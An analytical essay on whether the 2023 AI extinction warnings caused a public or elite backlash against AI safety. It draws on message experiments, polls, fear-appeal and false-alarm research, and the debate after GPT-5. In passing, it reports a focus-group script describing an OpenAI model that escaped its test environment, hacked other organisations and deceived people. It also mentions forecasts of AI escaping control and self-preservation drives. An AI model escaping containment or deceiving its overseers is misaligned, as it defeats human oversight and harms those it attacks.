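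The researchers could not tell whether the extinction messages put people off. To find out, they would have had to show the messages to one group and nothing to another, then ask both to sign the same petition. Their findings are still useful to a campaigner who can pay for only one advertisement. They are also relevant to the shaping version of the backlash argument, that different wording might have served the AI safety movement better.

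They explain the low score partly by terror management theory, the idea that people defend themselves against reminders of death by rejecting the message and holding on to what they already believe. They concede that nobody has directly tested this for AI. Their results fit the theory poorly, since weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but scored higher than extinction. People may simply find a weapon easier to picture than a machine that takes over the world.

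### Why people rejected the extinction statement

Researchers can also look for repulsion by asking people who disagree with a warning why they disagree. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and 26% disagreed. It then showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people on Prolific and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

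The most common reason, which 36% of them gave, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. About 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought that it was not yet a threat. About 9% expected people to stay in control, and as many mentioned the benefits of AI. Only 3%, or about ten people, called the idea science fiction, although commentators often do. These people mostly disputed the claim itself, and distrust of those who signed the statement is not among the recurring reasons that Rethink Priorities lists.

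Many of them objected in particular to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. One found it "a little extreme", and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". They had read the sentence as a claim that the risks were equally large, which is also how the press release's headline put it. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons "might provoke backlash", but adds that its data do not show this happening. Several participants rejected the comparison but still wanted action on AI. People are also poor judges of their own motives, so participants may have thought of some of their reasons afterwards.

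Events can refute the objection that AI is not yet dangerous. Engagious, a firm that runs focus groups, saw something like this in two rounds of dial tests in the summer of 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results for groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

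In the July round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer saw the danger as implausible fearmongering.

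Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it now openly admitted that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. The incident probably made a difference, since participants reacted to it so strongly, but the test cannot show how much of the change it caused. The summary does not give the number of participants or name a client.

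The July round is more relevant to the warnings of 2023 because both relied on the authority of famous people. Conservatives did not accept that authority, but this did not drive them into opposition. Whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, participants supported six specific policies, including government tests of AI systems, a compulsory "kill switch" and stronger controls on chip exports. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but warmer towards particular measures. Engagious also tested a script promising great benefits from AI, and participants did not believe many of its claims.

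### When frightening messages work

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. According to a common theory, people who are frightened by a message judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them, and whether the remedy would work and they could carry it out. If they believe in both the threat and the remedy, they act. If they believe in the threat but see no way to deal with it, they manage their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing whoever raised it.

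Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, broadly support this. Kim Witte and Mike Allen, in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they came with an effective remedy, and produced the most defensive reactions when they did not. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), pooled 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they included a remedy, and when they recommended a one-time action rather than a habit. The researchers found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired.

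The second finding counts against the idea that fear alone repels the public, and it is consistent with the small positive effects in the experiments on AI. The emphasis on remedies may help explain why those effects are so small. A smoker who reads a warning can stop smoking, but the extinction statement gave its readers nothing to do, and the pause letter called for action by laboratories and governments that ordinary readers could not take. The texts in the "Doomsday" packet even made people less confident in safety testing, a remedy that Altman, Amodei and others had proposed. Engagious' script, by contrast, followed the danger with a short list of specific measures.

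Health campaigners usually ask people to do something for their own good, but a law on AI would put most of its costs on a small number of companies and investors, who may find the law more frightening than the danger. Research on smokers and seat belts is therefore little help in predicting how they will react.

### The listeners nobody tested

Only one of these experiments reached people who build AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025), who was on a fellowship that supports AI safety research, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Each expert was randomly assigned to read one of four texts: a piece by Stuart Russell on the problem of controlling AI, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction.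 Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe.

Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the increase was too small to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Some reacted with the contempt that the backlash argument predicts. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", one wrote of the assigned text. Another complained that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations overtook it. But neither comment shows that the reading changed the person's mind, since both people may have held these views for years.

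The experiment was too small to show much about engineers. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to took part, and only 87 reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. About one in six participants worked in industry, so only a handful of them read each text. Their answers before the reading are more informative. Industry participants were more inclined than academics to think the risk of catastrophe was overstated, but they disagreed more strongly that safety work wastes time. Like Engagious' conservatives, they could doubt the warnings without opposing safety work.

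None of the experiments tested government officials or investors, and a survey of the public would be unlikely to include any of the people who shape AI policy. Suppose that 3,000 officials, investors and senior engineers largely determine how the United States treats AI. A random sample of 4,800 of the country's roughly 260 million adults would have about a one in twenty chance of including one of them. These people also hear warnings in a different setting from the participants in an experiment. A participant on Prolific reads five headlines and answers some questions for a few dollars, while a senator's adviser hears the same warning repeatedly over several years from people who want a particular law, and then hears from the companies that would have to obey it.

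Researchers could partly test whether extinction warnings provoke a backlash. They could send legislators' staff a briefing on AI policy, include a passage about extinction in half the copies, and record who agrees to a meeting. They could also show start-up founders a proposed licensing law, with or without the argument that AI might kill everyone, and ask how much they would give to a campaign against it. If the founders who read about extinction offered more, that would be direct evidence that the warning increased opposition. If both groups offered the same amount, it would suggest that they objected to the law rather than the warning.

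## Public opinion on AI risk since 2023

Experiments measure how people react in the few minutes after they read a warning, while polls repeated over several years cover a period in which people also heard the rebuttals, tried the chatbots and saw a new president take office. If the 2023 warnings turned the American public against AI safety, later polls should show fewer people worried about AI, or fewer who want the government to regulate it.

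Changing a poll question can easily shift the answers more than public opinion shifts in a year. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later Rethink Priorities described AI differently, offered more possible answers and found that 48% expected more good than harm. Trends are therefore reliable only when the wording stays the same, and Our World in Data, a research publication, notes that consistently worded data on AI are rare.

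Concern also differs from salience, which is how important people consider an issue relative to others. People can tell a pollster they are very concerned about AI but rarely think about it.

### Concern about AI in daily life

The Pew Research Center has the longest useful polling series. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The 2021 question included a short definition of AI, but the answer choices have not changed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

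The fieldwork dates in Pew Research Center (2026) place the jump in concern between mid-December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the first week of August 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were already out. Pew's figures cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the chatbots. But concern rose, whereas a public backlash would have lowered it, and three years later it had not fallen back.

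The average stayed steady despite large shifts in both directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The parties also moved in opposite directions. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell nine points from 2023 to June 2025, to 50%, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) puts the shares at 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats by June 2026.

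The Republican decline is the best evidence for a public backlash in any of these polls, but its timing weakens the case that the warnings caused it. In August 2023, after the most famous warnings, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, far more than among Democrats. If the warnings put Republicans off, they did so after a long delay, during which Trump returned to office. Pew's question is also about AI in daily life, so someone who has come to like chatbots might answer it differently without changing her mind about extinction or safety rules.

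### Concern about extinction

YouGov, a polling company, has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. On 20 November 2023, in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the figures were 18% and 25%. The total changed little, from 46% to 43%, although the extinction statement, the Senate hearings and the Bletchley summit all took place between the two polls. Both polls came after the pause letter, so they don't measure how worried people were before the warnings began.

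YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the latest figures. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

| Measure | Group | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |
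| | Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Conservatives | 45% | – | 44% |
| | Liberals | 42% | – | 61% |

On extinction, then, the gap opened because liberals moved, while on AI in daily life both sides did.

It is unclear whether YouGov conducted its 2026 poll before or after a resignation that September, which was part of a second round of warnings. If it was after, some of the rise among liberals may be a reaction to that news. Other polls suggest that the gap opened not long before the resignation. Pew found the parties level in June 2025. That October, data from Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, showed no statistically significant link between politics and overall concern about AI. In early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.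 YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that after the resignation, from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

These questions differ, so the sizes of their partisan gaps cannot be compared. But Republicans were not yet less worried than Democrats when the government dropped the language of safety in early 2025, so the new partisan gap cannot have caused that decision, though it may partly be a result of it.

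### Why the parties moved apart

Voters often take their opinion of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already trust. By this explanation, Republicans became less worried about AI because their president was enthusiastic about it, and Democrats became more worried for the same reason. A ranking of companies' reputations by Axios and Harris is consistent with this. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

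Trust in regulators has followed a similar pattern. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal. Democrats had become more skeptical because Republicans now controlled the regulators.

The flat figure for conservatives could still conceal a backlash. A great deal happened between 2023 and 2026 that might have worried anyone, and perhaps conservatives would have become more worried too if something had not held them back. Suppose that without it their concern would have risen by the same 19 points as the liberals'. The hidden effect is then the conservatives' change minus the liberals' change:

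(44 − 45) − (61 − 42) = −20 points

This calculation, called a difference in differences, is valid only if both groups would otherwise have moved together. If 10 of the liberals' 19 points came from dislike of Trump and the executives around him, events account for only 9, and the hidden effect on conservatives shrinks to −10. The calculation also does not identify what held conservatives back, which could have been annoyance with the people who gave the warnings or loyalty to a president who dismissed them.

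The flat line among conservatives is also consistent with a small backlash or a small success for the warnings. If each poll included about 600 conservatives, sampling error alone could produce a change of nearly six points between polls. The rise among liberals is much too large to be due to chance.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Three polls in September and October 2026 found widespread worry. Politico's is the most useful for judging whether there was a backlash, because it also covered a pause and the sincerity of the people giving warnings. Public First carried it out online with 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Seventy per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024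 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

In the same poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to carry on because of the benefits. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. The six-point difference is little evidence that opposition grew over those three years, because the two pollsters worded their questions differently. Rethink Priorities told people that some technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed, and it allowed a neutral answer, which 20% gave. YouGov's versions of the question that spring found 58% to 61% in favour, so differences in wording produced a gap of seven to ten points within weeks.

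The partisan difference is harder to dismiss. Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause in AI development did not vary with political identity, but in 2026, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured one.

Public First also asked about AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone. About half of the public thought these leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This bears on the second step of the causal argument, in which listeners decide that the people giving the warnings are unreliable. A substantial minority doubted the leaders' sincerity, but the question was about AI executives in 2026, so it doesn't show what people thought of the signatories in 2023.

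In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The 73% total is far above YouGov's 43% in November 2023, but the difference doesn't measure how much opinion changed, because people can more easily be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end of the human race", as YouGov worded it. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

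A week later, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", and that these worries, too, crossed party lines (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, especially when they have not thought about the subject. A question that mentions only a danger therefore exaggerates concern. Pollsters can reduce this bias by mentioning a drawback or offering a milder alternative. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% still said yes. When it offered four options on the pace of development, 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow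 down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some of the 48% who chose a pause in Public First's poll for Politico would probably have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

How pollsters recruit people also matters. Roser leaves out polls from online panels that anyone can join, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a randomly recruited Pew sample. YouGov uses a panel of volunteers, so its trends are more reliable than its exact levels. Still, Roser compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one.

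### Worry that few people acted on

In 2023 the public expressed concern about AI when asked but otherwise rarely thought about it. Rethink Priorities estimated that, in their daily lives, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's effects. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, the lowest share among the five dangers listed, while 42% picked nuclear war. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

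AI seems to have come to matter more to people in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share of workers very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026, with the question worded the same each time. Worry about one's own job is more likely to influence a vote than worry about human extinction. But none of these questions has people rank AI against prices, health care or immigration, as a proper measure of salience would.

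Even a good measure of salience can go out of date quickly. Pollsters speaking to The Argument, a political magazine, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court ended it. One pollster feared that it would take a crisis to make AI important to voters. Opinion polls about AI are equally poor at predicting votes, since a voter who wants strict rules may still choose a candidate who opposes them because of that candidate's tax promises.

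### A public backlash and an elite backlash

The polls make it unlikely that the warnings caused a large public backlash, in which ordinary people became less worried about AI or less willing to have it regulated. They contain hardly any evidence about an elite backlash against AI safety among officials, investors, executives and commentators.

Public opinion and federal policy clearly differed by the spring of 2026. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 citizens, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. The Trump administration had been seeking preemption, a federal ban on states passing their own AI laws, but only 31% supported it, while 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, surveyed voters three times in 2025 and reported overwhelming opposition to preemption in both parties. Since 30% were undecided in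 YouGov's poll, the wording of the institute's questions probably contributed to that result. Still, both conservatives and liberals in Engagious' focus groups supported states' right to pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.

These figures rule out the simplest explanation, that the warnings annoyed voters and politicians followed the voters. The warnings could still have caused a backlash by turning a small number of influential people against the movement, while most of the public kept worrying about AI but didn't care enough to object. This explanation depends on AI being a low priority for voters, which would let officials ignore a majority. But officials could have ignored that majority just as easily if donors or fear of China had persuaded them instead.

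## The charge of crying wolf

Critics say the AI safety movement cried wolf. In their account, its best-known figures warned in 2023 of imminent disaster, no disaster came, and influential people stopped believing them. If they are right, the warnings could have reduced support for the movement among officials and investors while the public stayed worried.

Some of these critics take the risks seriously. Two years after the pause letter, daveshap (2025), a former AI safety advocate, wrote in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, "Not only did the Pause fail to happen, but nothing bad happened either". Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist whose conversation with Bing had unsettled readers in 2023, said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount the predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled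 humanity*, Marcus fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever humans can, does arrive. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes some of the alarm to companies and commentators competing for attention.

### What people predicted in 2023

Few of the warnings included a date, and most of those that did were about what AI would be able to do. Hinton expected machines smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Amodei's July 2023 warning about AI and biological weapons had a timeframe of two to three years, the only one that has ended. He predicted an ability, not its use, so the absence of an attack does not refute him.

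Connor Leahy of Conjecture came closest to putting a date on extinction. Techdirt quotes him as saying, "I'm not even sure we'll get out of this decade!" He was expressing doubt more than making a forecast, and the decade has three years left. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said there would be no humans on the planet "in the not-too-distant future". Techdirt quotes the remark without its context, so it is unclear whether he attached a condition.

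Others gave a probability but no date. Dan Hendrycks put the chance of doom at 80%. According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it is effectively zero. Roughly 40% of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Hinton gave neither a date nor a probability when he spoke at a conference in May 2023 about machines that could outsmart people. "I'm not sure there is a solution", he said, according to Fortune (2023).

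Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if developers built superhuman AI, but he has repeatedly refused to say when they would build it.

| Who | Prediction in 2023 | Type | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "Substantial risk" that AI can supply the missing knowledge for biological weapons in two to three years | Dated | Period ended in July 2026 |
| Hinton | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Dated | Open until 2043 |
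| Leahy | Not sure humanity will survive the decade | Dated, no probability | Open until the decade ends |
| Hendrycks | 80% chance of doom | Undated | No deadline |
| Extinction statement | Extinction is a risk that deserves priority | Undated, no probability | No deadline |
| Yudkowsky | Everyone dies if developers build superhuman AI | Conditional | Condition not yet met |

None of these people predicted a catastrophe by 2026, so on this record the literal charge is false, though someone less prominent may have made such a prediction. Critics can reasonably reply that a warning with no deadline can never turn out wrong. Yudkowsky can indefinitely postpone the disaster he predicts, and a listener who has heard that everyone will die could understandably think he meant soon.

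### GPT-2 and the compute thresholds

The critics have a stronger case against past precautions than against past predictions. OpenAI released GPT-2 only partially in 2019 because it was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Many people remember the decision as a claim that the model was "too dangerous", and some now cite it as a failed prediction of doom. But OpenAI did raise an alarm about a particular model, and by Clark's own account that alarm was largely premature.

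OpenAI did not publish another open model of this kind until August 2025. Evans, a technology analyst, notes that the company had called openness too dangerous, but Meta and then several Chinese companies had since released excellent open models. He suggests that Altman may have decided relevance mattered more than principle. A company can abandon a precaution for commercial reasons even if the danger is real, but outsiders will find its next warning harder to believe.

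The compute thresholds are more damaging, because several groups proposed limits that ordinary models soon passed. According to Techdirt, the Center for AI Safety proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and Leahy suggested capping computing power at 10²⁴. The International Center for Future Generations wanted to ban the open release of advanced models trained with 10²⁵ or more. The Future of Life Institute proposed strict regulation from 10²⁵ upwards, which it said would apply to fewer than ten existing systems. A 2023 report from the Future Society, another nonprofit, classed models between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible existential risk if their goals were seriously wrong.

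A common rule of thumb shows how low the bottom of this range was. Training takes about six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which it released in July 2023, with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is eight times the lowest proposed limit. Anyone could download the model, and no catastrophe followed. The venture capitalist Krishnan Rohit said of the proposed limits, "It's always just a bit higher than where we are today".

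Weiss-Blatt writes that all these proposals "claimed that past thresholds would bring DOOM". This confuses a limit with a forecast. A council that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour does not predict that everyone who drives at 31 will crash. Still, to justify a ban, one has to think the danger above the limit is large enough to outweigh the ban's drawbacks, and Llama 2 is evidence that at 10²³ FLOP it was not. The case against a rule that only required audits or made developers liable for harm is weaker, because such a rule does less harm if the danger turns out to be small. The lowest limits were overreach in that they went beyond the evidence, and they helped give AI safety a reputation for false alarms even though nobody had made a false prediction.

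### How much a quiet year counts

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly. The chance of getting through the first three years safely is then

(1 − 0.10)^(3/10) ≈ 0.97

Someone who thinks there is no risk at all expects three quiet years with certainty. If you started out undecided between these two views, giving each 50%, then after three quiet years Bayes' rule gives the first view a probability of

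(0.5 × 0.97) / (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

So the quiet years have barely counted against it. It would take about 66 of them to bring the 50% down to a third. But a forecast of a 50% chance within three years falls that far in three:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.33

The same calculation works for other forecasts.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Chance of three quiet years | Belief in the forecast afterwards, starting from 50% |
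|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years | 97% | 49% |
| 80% over fifty years | 91% | 48% |
| 50% over seven years | 74% | 43% |
| 80% over ten years | 62% | 38% |
| 50% over three years | 50% | 33% |

Hendrycks's 80% could belong in either of two rows, depending on the period he had in mind, and the quiet years count against one version much more than the other. The third row is one way to quantify Leahy's doubt about the decade. Nobody in the earlier table made the forecast in the last row, but a listener who took "everyone will die" to mean something like it had good reason to become more sceptical.

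The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. Most people who gave the warnings expected the danger to come from systems much more capable than those of 2023, so they would put most of the risk in the later years, which makes the quiet early years even weaker evidence against the warnings. A sceptic can fairly object that the calm doesn't support a theory that predicts calm until the very end either. Testing such a theory before then requires checking its predictions about earlier developments, such as rapidly improving machines that evade human control.

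### Research on false alarms

People do not always revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so evidence of how they react to false alarms is useful. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave volunteers in a laboratory a series of warnings, A, B and C, before an electric shock. False alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour, and Breznitz then tried to separate the two. When volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves, most of those who did so acted as soon as warning A began, so he changed the time available.

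Researchers have found similar effects among people who work with alarms. Engineers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity so that they miss as few emergencies as possible. Operators who get many false alarms can come to trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often, according to research reviewed in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Findings on drivers are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports experiments in which participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. In some earlier simulator studies, drivers obeyed warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

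Tornado warnings provide evidence from real emergencies. About three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms, though the share varies from place to place. The economists Simmons and Sutter studied tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

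For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado event about what they had done. Their estimates imply that in a county with a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter about 39% lower. Yet people did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Most of the counties had false-alarm ratios above 50%, but about 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 out of 10. These ratings did not predict whether people acted. This does not fit the fable well, since the villagers know exactly how often the boy has lied. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution because most earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

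A later and larger study contradicts theirs. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act, with odds about 0.8% higher for each percentage point in their estimate. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, when the true figure was close to 90%. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 44% said they would be more critical of it. Neither this study nor the one by Trainor and colleagues is conclusive, because participants in both reported their own behaviour and counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

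### Warnings of an event that can happen only once

A tornado warning expires within hours, and then anyone can see whether it was right. People hear many such warnings, and some are correct. A warning of human extinction has no expiry date, and nobody would be left to see it come true. Anyone counting false alarms will therefore find that every past extinction warning looks like one, whether or not the danger is real. This makes the false-alarm ratio useless for judging how reliable these warnings are, although people may well use it anyway.

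The closest parallels are forecasts of a single great earthquake. In 1990 Iben Browning, a business consultant, gave a fifty-fifty chance of a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, on 3 December. Nearly all seismologists rejected the forecast, and no major earthquake occurred that day. Yet the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making people in the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared. In Los Angeles, a much-publicised amateur forecast failed in December 1976. Nineteen months later, half of the residents surveyed said they would still take a self-educated amateur's prediction seriously. Anxiety on Twitter also persisted in 2018 after the authorities in Hawaii announced that their warning of an incoming missile was false, UCI News reports.

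The research on tornadoes may understate the risk to AI safety in one respect, though. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm. AI safety has organised opponents who collect its old statements and repeat them to legislators, and an official is more likely than a householder to hear about every false alarm.

Earthquake alerts and AI warnings also differ in how much people lose by responding. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* explains that users of earthquake alerts should usually accept many false ones, because an alert is useful only if people lose less by acting on it than the damage it prevents. If the damage prevented is 100 times the loss from taking cover, it is worth acting on any alert with more than a 1% chance of being right, so up to 99 alerts in 100 can be false.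 AI safety advocates reason in much the same way when they ask for precautions against an unlikely catastrophe. But someone who takes cover loses a minute, while a company that stops training models for years loses a great deal, and so will accept far fewer false alarms. The rule also fails if the loss of humanity counts as practically infinite, since it then justifies acting on almost any warning, however poor the evidence.

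### GPT-5 and the claim of refutation

The charge reached the top of the American government in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 7th (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). Altman had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject and said it made him feel "useless". GPT-5 set records on several tests, but users ran into technical faults and were angry that OpenAI had withdrawn its older models, a decision it soon reversed. Many felt that GPT-5 was worse than those models in everyday use.

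David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, responded that weekend with a long post on X, Fortune (2025) reported. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote. He said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he said, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. He added that models were still "at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people had to give them goals and check their work. He conceded that this could change. Tyler Cowen reprinted the post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) and agreed with it, though he liked GPT-5. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further and said the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

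Sacks had a point against the theory that a single company would race ahead as soon as its model could help with research. Anyone who held that theory should have been less confident in it by the summer of 2025. But neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement included that prediction, and competition between five companies does not make any of their models easier to control. A disappointing product is also poor evidence about AI twenty years from now.

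People who had given the warnings replied that GPT-5 disappointed mainly because of its name. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* said that it was not a step change, but that "we shouldn't have expected it to be". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, called it a big advance on GPT-4 that had arrived in stages, through the models in between. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued similarly that OpenAI had not used a much larger model, and that GPT-5 fell exactly on the trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI can complete. The newsletter also reported new METR research suggesting that such tests might overstate how useful AI was in practice, because models often wrote code that worked but that programmers could not use as written. It expressed concern that people like Sacks would now have "a false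 sense of security". That same month, Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, described the people giving warnings as more panicked and harder to dismiss.

For Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist interviewed 20 people working on AI safety or governance that autumn and found them still committed. Most now thought dangerous systems were slightly further off than they had a year earlier. "Thank God we have more time", said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might escape control, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". That is true of his own argument, but Leahy and Tegmark had made the danger sound imminent. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that even if AGI came slightly later, it was still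 far closer than experts used to expect. They had once thought it many decades away, and most now expected it in anywhere from a few years to 20 years.

The government had dropped the language of safety in early 2025, months before GPT-5 appeared, so disappointment with the model cannot have caused that decision. Sacks and Krishnan were using that disappointment to defend a policy they already had, which fits the pretext version of the backlash argument. Earlier quiet years might still have helped to persuade them, but neither post shows that they had ever believed the warnings.

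### Whether later warnings lost credit

If people had grown tired of false alarms, they should have become less receptive with each new one, but polls show no such decline in the public as a whole. The evidence on AI experts is thinner. In Field's survey, published in early 2025, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 42% that AGI was too far away to worry about, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek self-preservation and resources. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Since they had barely heard the arguments, their lack of concern probably didn't come from seeing 2023 and 2024 pass quietly.

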